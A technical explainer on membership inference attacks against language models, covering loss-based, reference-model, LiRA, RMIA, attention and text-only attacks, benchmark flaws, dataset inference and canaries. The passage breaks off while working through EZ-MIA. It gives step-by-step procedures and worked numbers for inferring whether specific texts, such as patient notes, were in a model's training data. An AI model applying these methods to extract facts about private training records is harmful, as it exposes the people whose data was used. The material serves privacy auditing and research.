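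CAMIA also measures how much the losses fluctuate and whether any are unusually high or low, then combines the signals into one test. On scientific papers from MIMIR, again with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Brave reports that the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 20.11% to 32.00%. Testing 1,000 papers took about 38 minutes on one graphics processor. CAMIA needs the loss of every token, so someone who sees only a chatbot's replies cannot run it, although Chang and colleagues call their setting black-box.

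### Shadow and reference models

The most direct way to find out how predictable a text is without training on it is to ask another model. In the simplest version, the attacker subtracts one loss from another:

reference score = loss on the target model − loss on the reference model

A strongly negative score suggests membership. The reference model should have learned from similar data that did not include the text, and such a model is hard to find. Shi and colleagues used smaller models from the same family as references, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for the 65-billion-parameter one. The smaller models had trained on the same data, including the members, so subtracting their loss removed part of the signal. The average AUC was 0.66, no better than the plain loss. Chang and colleagues warn that using an unrelated model makes the comparison inaccurate because its architecture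 and training differ.

Wu and Cao describe a workaround called SPV-MIA. The attacker has the target model generate a large amount of text and trains the reference model on it, hoping that the text resembles the target's training data in style and structure. But the generated text can also contain details from the training data, in which case the reference model is no longer a neutral comparison.

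In Shokri and colleagues' 2016 attack, the attacker builds several imitations of the target, called shadow models. The attacker trains them on data they already hold, so they know which records each one trained on. They then label the shadow models' responses by whether the record was in the training data, and use these examples to train a classifier that makes the final decision. The attacker doesn't have to devise a formula for the score, but the shadow models must imitate the target well, and the classifier must learn rules that hold across many different records.

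Building the imitations takes a lot of compute, which long kept this approach from being used on large language models. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning existing models instead of building new ones. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model on a chosen dataset knows exactly which texts are members, so labelled examples are effectively unlimited. The classifier takes a sequence of measurements, one set per token, which raised AUC by 5 points compared with averaging them. More varied training data also helped, as 600 samples from each of 30 combinations of model and dataset worked better than 18,000 samples from a single combination. A classifier trained only on transformers, the standard design for language models, also worked on three other kinds of model without further training. This suggests that the trace fine-tuning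 leaves in the losses does not depend much on the architecture.

### The likelihood ratio attack

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues' 2021 paper, calibrates the test separately for each record. It runs as follows.

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of texts, so that about half the models have trained on the text in question and half have not.
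2. They compute the text's loss on every model. They fit one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the losses from models that trained on the text, and another to the losses from models that did not.
3. They compute the text's loss on the target model and compare how well the two curves explain it.

The score is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the target's loss:

LiRA(x) = N(loss; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(loss; μ_out, σ²_out)

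N is the height of a normal curve with the given mean and variance. Suppose the losses of models that trained on a text have a mean of 2.8, the losses of the others have a mean of 3.0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The target's loss is 2.82, which is 0.2 standard deviations from the first mean and 1.8 from the second. Because the spreads are equal, the ratio simplifies to

e^((1.8² − 0.2²)/2) = e^1.6 ≈ 5

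A loss of 2.82 is about five times as likely if the target model was trained on the text as if it was not. If the chance of membership was 50% before seeing the loss, this would raise it to 83%. If it was 0.1%, this would raise it to only about 0.5%.

A ratio of 5 is fairly weak evidence by the field's standards. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) counts a record as memorized only if the natural logarithm of the ratio is at least 4, a ratio of about 55. To meet that threshold in our example, the target's loss would have to be 2.70 or lower. A loss that low would occur about 16% of the time if the model had trained on the text and about 0.1% of the time if it had not. An auditor using this threshold would therefore usually fail to detect the text even when the model had trained on it.

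The plain loss threshold does not use these per-text curves. Suppose a stock disclaimer has an average loss of 1.50 on models that trained on it and 1.52 on models that did not, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 1.52 is far lower than Marta's 2.03, but the ratio is 0.98, so it is not evidence of membership. When a test must choose between two fully specified possibilities, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test finds more members than the likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* notes that this guarantee holds for LiRA only if the losses follow normal distributions.

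The procedure above is the online version of LiRA, in which some reference models must be trained on the text being tested, so an attacker has to train new models for each new text. In the offline version, the attacker uses only models that have not seen the text and measures how unusual the target's loss would be for a non-member. In the example, a non-member would get a loss of 2.82 or lower about 3.6% of the time. The offline version takes less computation, but the attacker has no estimate of the loss a member would get.

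LiRA needs many reference models to estimate its curves. When Hayes and colleagues attacked a 140-million-parameter language model, going from 1 reference model to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, going from 8 to 64 raised it by a further 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. The AUC also depends on what the attacker measures. LiRA reached 0.678 using the loss and 0.576 using logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

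### Fewer reference models with RMIA

Sajjad Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) in 2024 to work with only a few reference models, sometimes one or two. The attacker first calculates how much more probable the text is under the target model than under the average reference model:

α(x) = p_target(x) / average of p_reference(x)

They then calculate the same ratio for a large set Z of other texts from a similar source. The final score is the share of those texts that x beats by at least a factor γ:

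RMIA(x) = share of texts z in Z for which α(x) / α(z) ≥ γ

Suppose α(x) is 1.3 and γ is 1. If 9,700 of 10,000 other texts have a ratio of 1.3 or less, the score is 0.97. LiRA estimates both an average and a spread for each text from however many models the attacker can train. RMIA estimates only an average from the models and uses the other texts to test whether the result is unusual.

Hayes and colleagues found that this helps only for a certain range of reference model counts. With 4 reference models, RMIA's AUC was 0.643 and LiRA's was 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. LiRA also did better with just 1 or 2 models, where RMIA was expected to have the advantage. In a comparison of the offline versions on a smaller model, RMIA did better even with about 64 reference models.

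RMIA also has trouble at very low false positive rates. With 10,000 comparison texts, the score can take only about 10,000 different values, so many texts tie at the top and the attacker can't set a threshold between them. Hayes and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs about a million comparison texts to reach a false positive rate of one in a million. When they used 10,000 texts and raised γ to 1.1 or more, the attack found no members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but with 300,000 texts it found some again.

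### Modelling token losses jointly

Carlini and colleagues developed LiRA on classifiers, which give one answer per record. A language model gives a loss for each token, and standard LiRA averages these losses before fitting its curves. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, by Rossi, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, shows that averaging can discard much of the evidence.

Suppose a surname is a single token that appears twice in a text. Across reference models, the loss on each occurrence has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9. Training on the text lowers the second loss by 0.5 and leaves the first unchanged. The sum of the losses has a standard deviation of about 0.97, so it changes by only about half a standard deviation, which is unremarkable. The difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.22, so it changes by more than two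 standard deviations. An attack that keeps only the sum or average of the losses misses this larger change.

The multivariate version of LiRA therefore replaces the single loss with the whole list of token losses, S:

LiRA(x) = N(S; μ_in, Σ_in) / N(S; μ_out, Σ_out)

Each μ is now a list of average losses, one per token. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, a table that records how much each token's loss varies and how it varies with each other token's loss. For a text of 128 tokens, the table has 8,256 distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen models. The researchers therefore shrank the estimated table towards a simple one in which all tokens vary equally and independently. They also used one shared table for members and non-members, which doubled the number of models available to estimate it. Neither step requires training more models.

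To test this, they trained 64 models of each type on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves. They took 10,000 test sequences and put each into the training data of half the models. They then attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as references. The paper reports that the new approach uncovers up to 87.5 times more memorization than standard LiRA. It measures memorization by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%, not by how much text a model can recite.

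In the detailed results, the 87.5-fold increase comes from an LSTM, a small, older type of network, which the researchers trained from scratch. Its true positive rate rose from 0.01% to 0.87%. Standard LiRA did no better than guessing, since its true positive rate of 0.01% equaled the false positive rate. Each model had roughly 5,000 members, so the number correctly flagged rose from about one in every two models to about 44 per model. For Pythia 1B, a pre-trained language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the conversations, the rate rose from 2.72% to 18.81%. This increase is only sevenfold, but it is of much more practical interest.

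Modelling the correlations did not always help. On Pythia, a simpler version that kept the token losses separate but treated them as independent did slightly better, at 20.72%. Most of the gain seems to have come from not averaging the tokens and from sharing the variance estimates. When the test sequences were random strings of tokens, which models memorize easily, the independent version found 95% of members in the LSTM, compared with 31% for the joint version. Random tokens have few real correlations, so the extra entries in the table probably added mostly noise. With fewer than 16 reference models, an attack on the average loss did slightly better than both versions.

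### Attacks that see only text

Someone who sees only a chatbot's replies lacks the probabilities needed to compute any of the scores above. One option is to estimate those probabilities. PETAL, a 2025 attack, compares the words the model generates with the actual next words and uses similarity in meaning as a stand-in for probability. This loses some accuracy. On 32-token excerpts from WikiMIA, *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) measured an average AUC of 0.61 for PETAL and 0.69 for the real perplexity.

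In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the target model on the content of each record. They had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about the record, such as what rating viewers gave a particular television series, and labelled the record a member if the target model answered at least two correctly. The attack needs no probabilities or reference models.

Chen and colleagues tested their quiz attack on models including GPT-4o and LLaMA 2. They collected recent news, fiction and film data, plus synthetic medical records, to reduce the chance that a model already knew the answers. They then fine-tuned each model on half the records and used the other half as non-members. The quiz had an average AUC of 0.873, against 0.667 for three earlier attacks. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier attacks ran only on the four open models, while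 the quiz average includes GPT-4o, where it worked best. Plain questions worked better than elaborate ones, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.72 on the film data, and questions about text worked better than questions about numbers.

A model that guesses at random among four options reaches the pass mark of two correct answers out of four about 26% of the time, so the rule would flag roughly a quarter of non-members even if the model knew nothing about them. Requiring four correct answers would reduce this to about 0.4%, but would also miss members for which the model gets one answer wrong. Asking more questions would allow a finer threshold than the five possible scores do now. The quiz also tests knowledge of facts rather than exposure to a document, so a model that had read the same facts elsewhere would pass too.

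An attacker can test for membership without running the model. Before training, developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It typically gets its vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that are frequent in a sample of text. If the sample includes many documents about one obscure drug, the drug's name may become a token of its own. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) describes attacks that look for such traces. One counts how many of a dataset's distinctive tokens appear in the vocabulary. A likelihood-ratio version gives more weight to tokens that are common in the dataset and rare elsewhere. These attacks can identify whole datasets but not single records, and a developer may have built the tokenizer from different text than the model was trained on.

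### Attacks that look inside the model

AttenMIA, an attack by Zaree and colleagues, needs access to the model's full weights. It uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. Each of the transformer's many layers has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of attention weights, adding up to 1, over the tokens it can draw on. Zaree and colleagues hypothesize that these attention patterns are more concentrated, and change more consistently from layer to layer, for text the model has trained on.

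They measure this in several ways. One is the barycentre, the average position a token attends to:

cᵢ = Σⱼ j × Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. If a token divides its attention equally between positions 2 and 6, its barycentre is 4. If in the next layer it attends only to position 6, the barycentre has drifted by 2. Other measures compare the complete patterns of neighbouring layers. In a second set of tests, the attacker removes some tokens, replaces some, or puts an unrelated passage in front of the text, and records how much the attention changes. A small neural network then learns to separate members from non-members using all these measurements.

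On 32-token WikiMIA excerpts, with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the version based on altered text reached an AUC of 0.996 and found 87.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On MIMIR, the same version's results for Pythia models ranged from near-perfect on code and mathematics to AUCs of 0.66 to 0.71 on general web text. The attack needs no shadow models, but its neural network has to train on texts whose membership the attacker already knows, and an outsider seldom has such texts for a commercial model. The network can also learn any other difference between members and non-members, such as the dates of the texts. It is also unclear why the attack works, because Zaree and colleagues report in one place that altering a text shifts the attention more for members, and in another that members' attention stays more stable.

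Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, change the model instead of the text. They work with questions and answers. The attacker first records three numbers for the correct next token: its loss, its logit, and a projection, which reduces the model's internal state to one value by measuring it along a random direction. The attacker then adjusts the weights θ one small step in the direction that makes the answer less likely:

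θ′ = θ + η × ∇loss

The gradient ∇loss measures how the loss responds to each weight, and η, here about 0.01, sets the size of the step. Training steps in the opposite direction, so this step causes a tiny amount of unlearning. The attacker then records the three numbers again, along with the distance the internal state has moved, and a simple classifier uses the seven values to classify the record as a member or non-member. The attacker restores the original weights before testing the next record.

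Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three models of between 1 and 4 billion parameters on the members of three question-and-answer datasets. G-Drift's AUC was between 0.90 and nearly 1.00, and it was the highest in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Min-K% narrowly beat it in the other. However, some of the non-members were questions with deliberately wrong answers. A model that has already learned the capital of France will respond differently to "Paris" and "Lyon" even if neither answer was in its fine-tuning data, so the classifier may have partly learned to separate true answers from false ones.

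Their ablation, which removed some of the measurements to see how much each contributed, also suggests that the unlearning step adds little. For the LLaMA model on WikiMIA, the AUC was 0.960 with all seven values and 0.950 with only the three recorded before the step. The drift was hard to interpret. Loss and logit changed almost equally for members and non-members, and the clearest difference was that the projection moved less for members. An auditor with access to the weights might therefore get most of the benefit from the model's internal state without changing the model.

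## Whether the attacks work on pre-trained models

Most early evidence for membership inference on language models came from fine-tuned models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five attacks on pre-trained models: the plain loss, the zlib score, Min-K%, the neighbourhood attack and a comparison with a reference model. Their main targets were Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data was the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text with an official test set. Duan and colleagues took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, so both groups had the same mix of sources and dates. They released the texts and code as MIMIR.

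The attacks barely beat guessing. On samples from the whole Pile, the plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 against the 12-billion-parameter model, and the reference-model attack, the best of the five, had 0.558. Among seven individual sources, only code from GitHub gave any AUC above 0.6, and the highest was about 0.72. Larger models were slightly easier to attack, and removing duplicates from the training data made the attacks slightly weaker.

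Duan and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to how developers pre-train models. They attacked Pythia at successive points in its training, each time using members it had just seen. The AUC started near 0.5, rose quickly over a few thousand steps, then fell as the model saw more data. Early in training, a model has many parameters for each example it has seen, so it can overfit, and overfitting becomes harder as it sees more data. But in another family of models, which developers trained on the same data several times, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes.

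The other cause is that text outside the training data often overlaps with text in it. In the average Wikipedia non-member, about a third of seven-word runs also appeared in the training data. For GitHub, the figure was 77%.

Yet a tiny edit is enough to hide a real member. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each training text with a random one and ran the loss attack again. It flagged none of the altered texts, even at a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of non-members. This is partly because an out-of-place word raises the loss sharply. But an altered copy of a confidential memo would still contain almost everything worth protecting, and the attack would classify it as a text the model had never seen.

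### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Other researchers reported AUCs above 0.7 on pre-trained models at about the same time. To find out why, Duan and colleagues kept the model, the attacks and the source of the members the same and changed only the non-members. The table shows the AUCs on Wikipedia text for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Attack | Non-members from the Pile's test set | Only those with low overlap | Articles created from August 2023 |
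|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| zlib score | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The middle column excludes every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word runs with the training data. The last column uses non-member articles written years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which dates from before March 2020. The model had memorized the same amount in every column, but it predicted text about the events of 2023 less accurately, and would have done so whichever older articles it had been trained on.

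WikiMIA, the benchmark behind many of the high scores, has the same flaw, because it also separates members from non-members by date. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) kept the recent articles but replaced the older ones with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set, which the Pythia models had never trained on. Neither group then contained any members, yet Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of about 0.7, roughly its score with real members. When both groups came from the same period, its AUC was close to 0.5.

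The most direct check is to guess membership without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) did this for eight published benchmarks. Some of its blind methods looked for dates in the text, while others counted words or searched for short strings that were much more common among members. On every benchmark, the blind method beat the best published attack. Six of the eight benchmarks appear below.

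| Benchmark | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, split by date | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

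The clues were often trivial. On WikiMIA, classifying a text as a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. For the arXiv papers from all earlier months, checking whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later was enough.

The Gutenberg benchmark shows how hard such clues are to remove. Its members and non-members were all books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its site later, after a link in the header it puts on each book had changed from ".htm" to ".html". A blind baseline that ignored the formatting still found 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Even a one-month gap left clues in the arXiv papers. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a string from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

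Das and colleagues describe the existing attacks as "worse than chance", which is a little harsh. Most of their baselines were trained on labelled members and non-members of the same benchmark, unlike attacks such as Min-K%, and some of the margins are tiny. But a blind baseline can discredit a benchmark without beating the attacks. If it scores 0.799 where guessing should score 0.5, an attack that scores 0.796 on the same texts may be using no information from the model.

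Zaree and colleagues report an AUC of 0.996 for AttenMIA on WikiMIA. AttenMIA's classifier is trained on four-fifths of the labelled texts and tested on the rest, so it may partly have learned to tell old articles from new ones. Only its improvement over a text-only classifier trained on the same examples could reflect membership, and such classifiers already do very well on WikiMIA.

AttenMIA's results on MIMIR are lower, at 0.73 to 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.66 to 0.71 for general web pages, and even some of the MIMIR results look inflated. On mathematics problems, Zaree and colleagues report AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for the plain perplexity attack on Pythia models, while Duan and colleagues measured about 0.49 for the plain loss attack on the same source and model sizes. Perplexity and loss rank texts in the same order, so the difference must come from the texts or the models. Duan and colleagues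 used versions of Pythia trained without duplicates, but removing duplicates had only a modest effect elsewhere. It is more likely that Zaree and colleagues used non-members selected for low overlap. AttenMIA's web-page result is the most informative, because perplexity scored only 0.52 to 0.54 there, so members and non-members were evidently not easy to tell apart.

### The strongest attack at scale

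An attack that needs a lot of compute may succeed even where attacks that need little do poorly. Duan and colleagues left out LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, because of the compute it requires. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the 4,000-model study, tests LiRA on models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

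The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on C4, a large collection of web text. In the main experiments, each attack used 128 reference models. The attacker also knew the target's architecture and how it was trained, and had data from the same source. Few real attackers would have these advantages, so the results are close to an upper limit on what attacks with fewer resources could achieve against the same models.

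Each target went through its data once, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a widely used rule for getting the most from a given computing budget. The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These figures show a real signal, but they can't be used to predict how well the attacks would work on a model with 100 billion parameters. Hayes and colleagues suggest that random differences between training runs may account for some of the drop at 489 million parameters. When they held the dataset at about 8.3 million texts and changed only the size of the model, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

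Repeating training data had a larger effect than any choice of model size. Two passes over half the data raised the AUC of a small model from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A developer who repeats part of the corpus, such as an encyclopedia, probably exposes that part more than the rest.

An attack's verdicts on individual texts can also depend on luck, even when its average performance is stable. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. A model of this size would normally get far more data, and training on so little makes it easier to attack. The AUC was 0.752 and barely changed from run to run, but many individual verdicts did. At a 2% false positive rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of members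 were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, meaning that between about 41% and 59% of the 127 runs flagged them. For 39.8% of members, two runs picked at random would disagree at least 40% of the time.

One likely reason is the order of the training data. Texts used late in training were more vulnerable than texts used early, and a new random seed changes the order.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that many correct verdicts do not reflect reliable inference. This is right about a person's risk before training, but it can mislead about what a flag means once the model is trained. If a test flags a certain member in half of the training runs, and flags non-members only 2% of the time on average, a flag still multiplies the odds of membership by about 25. A negative result is much weaker evidence. An audit that clears a hospital's records on one model is little guide to what the same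 audit would find if the hospital trained the model again on identical data.

### OLMo-Detect

The best current evidence on larger models comes from *OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark that Shi, Xiang and colleagues released in October 2026. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters whose developers published all the training data. It covers pre-training, then mid-training on smaller amounts of high-quality data, and then post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

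For each of nine types of text, Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried to remove the clues that had spoiled earlier benchmarks.

1. They took candidate non-members from the same source as the training data, either from an official held-out set or from material that OLMo 2's developers had not used. If the developers had rejected a text for low quality, it qualified only if it had fallen just short of their threshold.
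2. They searched the whole training corpus for every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate, and dropped the candidate if 20% or more of its runs appeared there. The non-members they kept had an average overlap of 5.3%.
3. They searched the training data for an equally large set of members with nearly the same word frequencies and total length and, where dates were available, the same spread of dates.
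4. They ran a blind word-counting classifier on the result. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every type of text.

They then ran 15 unsupervised attacks, which need no labelled examples, and 3 supervised ones, which learn from texts of known membership. The best unsupervised attack was the zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest, with an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66, and Min-K%++, which its creators had presented as an improvement, reached only 0.56. The best supervised attack, a version of CAMIA, also reached 0.68. When it judged a type of text it had not trained on, its AUC fell to 0.61, which is closer to what an outsider could expect.

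An attack with an AUC of 0.68 is of little help in finding individual records. If members' and non-members' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the attack would have a true positive rate of about 5% at a 1% false positive rate. With 100 members among 100,000 candidates, it would flag about 5 members and 999 non-members.

The attacks did much better than average on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that people wrote specifically as a dataset. The eight best attacks had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K, and 0.90 on a version from post-training that includes worked solutions. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the zlib score's AUC on GSM8K was 0.99. The eight attacks averaged 0.59 on all the types of text other than curated mathematics, and 0.50 on academic papers.

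The uniform style of the GSM8K problems may play a part in this, though no experiment has isolated its effect. Mathematical content alone does not explain it, because mathematics pages from the web scored only 0.57. Repetition alone does not explain it either, because posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, scored only about 0.61 even though they appeared six times each in the same stage of training, as the GSM8K problems did. The result is encouraging for anyone checking whether a model trained on the questions of a mathematics test, but it doesn't carry over to emails or news articles.

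Larger models were easier to attack, but size made little difference above 13 billion parameters. The average AUC of the better unsupervised attacks rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, then by only 0.01 more at 32 billion. A few tests on other model families, including the newer OLMo 3, gave similar results. GSM8K was again highly detectable, while web text was only weakly detectable.

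The overlap filter in the second step may have made the attacks look better than they are. Duan and colleagues found that a similar filter raised the AUC of the plain loss on Wikipedia from 0.516 to 0.666, and a classifier that counts single words cannot detect the unusual phrasing that such a filter selects for. But the academic papers passed through the same filter and still gave an AUC of 0.50, so the filter does not inflate every result. Without it, some of the non-members would be near-copies of training text.

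Shi, Xiang and colleagues also made a mismatched version, in which they drew the members at random instead of matching them to the non-members. This changed the attacks' AUCs by up to 0.42, in directions that were hard to predict. On mathematics pages from the web, the mismatch raised the AUC of plain perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. Lowering all the scores from a mismatched benchmark therefore doesn't correct them.

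### From one text to a collection

A novelist with a complaint has hundreds of passages to test, and weak evidence adds up. Suppose an attack's AUC is 0.55, so that the average scores of members and non-members differ by about d = 0.18 standard deviations. With n passages in each group, the difference between the two averages, measured in units of its own expected error, is

z = d × √(n / 2)

For 100 passages, z is about 1.3, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. For 1,000 passages, z is about 4.0, and the chance falls to about 1 in 28,000. The attack is still nearly useless on a single passage. The calculation assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that the passages are independent, which is optimistic for passages from a single book.

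Maini and colleagues built a method called dataset inference on this principle. The person making the complaint supplies a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a validation set of comparable text that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's token probabilities then runs the test.

1. They split each set into two halves, A and B.
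2. They compute 52 membership scores for every passage in the A halves and fit a simple linear model that learns which scores best separate suspect passages from validation passages. This step is there because no single attack works on every type of text.
3. They apply the fitted model to the B halves, which gives one combined score per passage.
4. They use a t-test, a standard test for comparing averages, to judge whether the suspect passages score significantly closer to "member" than the validation passages do.

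Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia models with all 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for every subset. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one measured if the developer had not used the data. For more than half the subsets, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two sets that the model had never trained on, the p-value was never below 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation of copyright infringement, but many of the p-values were 10⁻³⁰ or less. Larger models and duplicated training data made the test more sensitive.

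In 2024 Haritz Puerto and colleagues adapted the method to individual long documents and collections of them by combining their paragraphs' scores. Later versions also require less access to the model. *CatShift*, the method in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), uses only the model's output text, but the auditor must fine-tune the model on part of the disputed dataset and measure how much its answers change on the rest. According to the paper, the answers change more if the dataset was in the original training data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also avoids token probabilities, but makes an exception for developers who trained on fewer than half of the samples.

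None of this helps a thief who has only one patient's note to test.

### What would count as proof

With enough passages, any small difference between the two sets can produce a tiny p-value, just as a weak membership signal can. Suppose an editor has polished the published chapters, and a model that has seen neither the chapters nor the drafts predicts the chapters slightly better as a result. If this produces an AUC of 0.55, then 1,000 passages will give a p-value of 1 in 28,000, and the novelist will accuse an innocent company. The early DNA test failed in much the same way.

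Maini and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the two sets to come from the same distribution and the validation set to have stayed private. They suggest that rejected drafts could meet both conditions, but they tested the method on the Pile's ready-made splits, which already came close to meeting them.

In 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues argued more generally that membership inference cannot prove a model was trained on someone's data. A convincing proof needs a known false positive rate, which is how often the test would give a positive result for a model trained without the data. The direct way to measure this rate is to train the same model many times without the novel and run the test on each copy. Nobody outside the company can do this, and the company itself could hardly afford it for a large model. The usual substitute is to test other texts on the same model, but this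 gives the right rate only if those texts differ from the novel in nothing except membership in the training data.

Florian Braun (2026) states the condition precisely in *Excess Separability*, a paper on detecting whether models have trained on benchmark questions. If the model had trained on neither set, someone who saw only a text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Splits by date and comparisons between different websites fail this condition. Newly commissioned texts that imitate the originals and held-out portions of a training corpus meet it approximately. Only a random split made before training meets it exactly.

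Correcting for a mismatch afterwards is difficult. Braun's method trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, then subtracts an estimate of how much of the classifier's success comes from surface differences between the texts. In audits of real models, that estimate varied more than the random variation the test was supposed to allow for. The paper's one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the correction.

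Randomly inserted canaries avoid the problem because the owner of the text creates the comparison before publishing. Suppose a publisher prepares two random strings of characters for each of 200 articles. For each article, it tosses a coin to choose which string to put on the page, where a crawler will collect it, and keeps the other secret. Once a company releases a model, the publisher or a court's expert compares the model's loss on the two strings in each pair. If the company never trained on the articles, the published string will have the lower loss in about 100 of the 200 pairs. The probability that it would have the lower loss in 125 or more pairs by luck is about 1 in 4,000.

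That figure doesn't depend on how the company trained the model or what else was in its data, because the randomness comes from the coin tosses. The publisher has in effect played the membership game without the company's cooperation. The signal can also be weak. In this example, the published string wins only 62.5% of the time.

A positive result shows that the strings were in the training data, but not that the company took them from the publisher's own site, since another site may have copied the articles. A company can also filter out strings that look like gibberish, and if each string appears only once among trillions of training tokens, it may have no detectable effect on the model. Repeating a string across many pages would strengthen the signal, but would also make deduplication software more likely to delete it. The publisher also has to choose the strings at random and add them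 before publication, so the method doesn't work for a novel that has been on the web since 2015 without them.

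## Whether the attacks work on fine-tuned models and retrieved documents

Fine-tuned models should be easier to attack than pre-trained ones, because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. A hospital might fine-tune a model on only 10,000 patient notes, and private notes like these are also less likely than web pages to have near-copies elsewhere.

The attacker may also have an unusually good reference model, because many organizations fine-tune an open-weight model that anyone can download. This base model has the same architecture, tokenizer and pre-training as the tuned one, so any difference between their predictions comes from the fine-tuning.

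Only part of that difference comes from memorization, because a model tuned on hospital notes also gets better at predicting hospital notes in general. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 synthetic educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on similar texts that the model had not seen. An attack has to detect the extra improvement on the training texts, which averaged only 0.062 here.

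### EZ-MIA

JetBrains' attack, EZ-MIA (for "error zone"), looks for this extra improvement where the tuned model still makes mistakes (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*).

1. The attacker runs the text through the tuned model and the base model, and records the probability each gives to every actual next token.
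2. They keep only the positions where the tuned model's top guess is wrong.
3. At each of these positions, they compute the shift δ = log p_tuned − log p_base.
4. They add up the upward shifts to get P and the sizes of the downward shifts to get N. The score is P / N.
5. They label the text a member if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on the sentence about Marta and the ferryman, and the model's top guess is still wrong at five tokens.

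| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.41 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 0.04 | +1.39 |
| two | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| silver | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.51 |
| buttons | 0.005 | 0.05 | +2.30 |

P is 4.10 and N is 0.73, so the score is about 5.6. Doubling every shift would leave the score unchanged, which helps when comparing texts whose probabilities fluctuate by different amounts.

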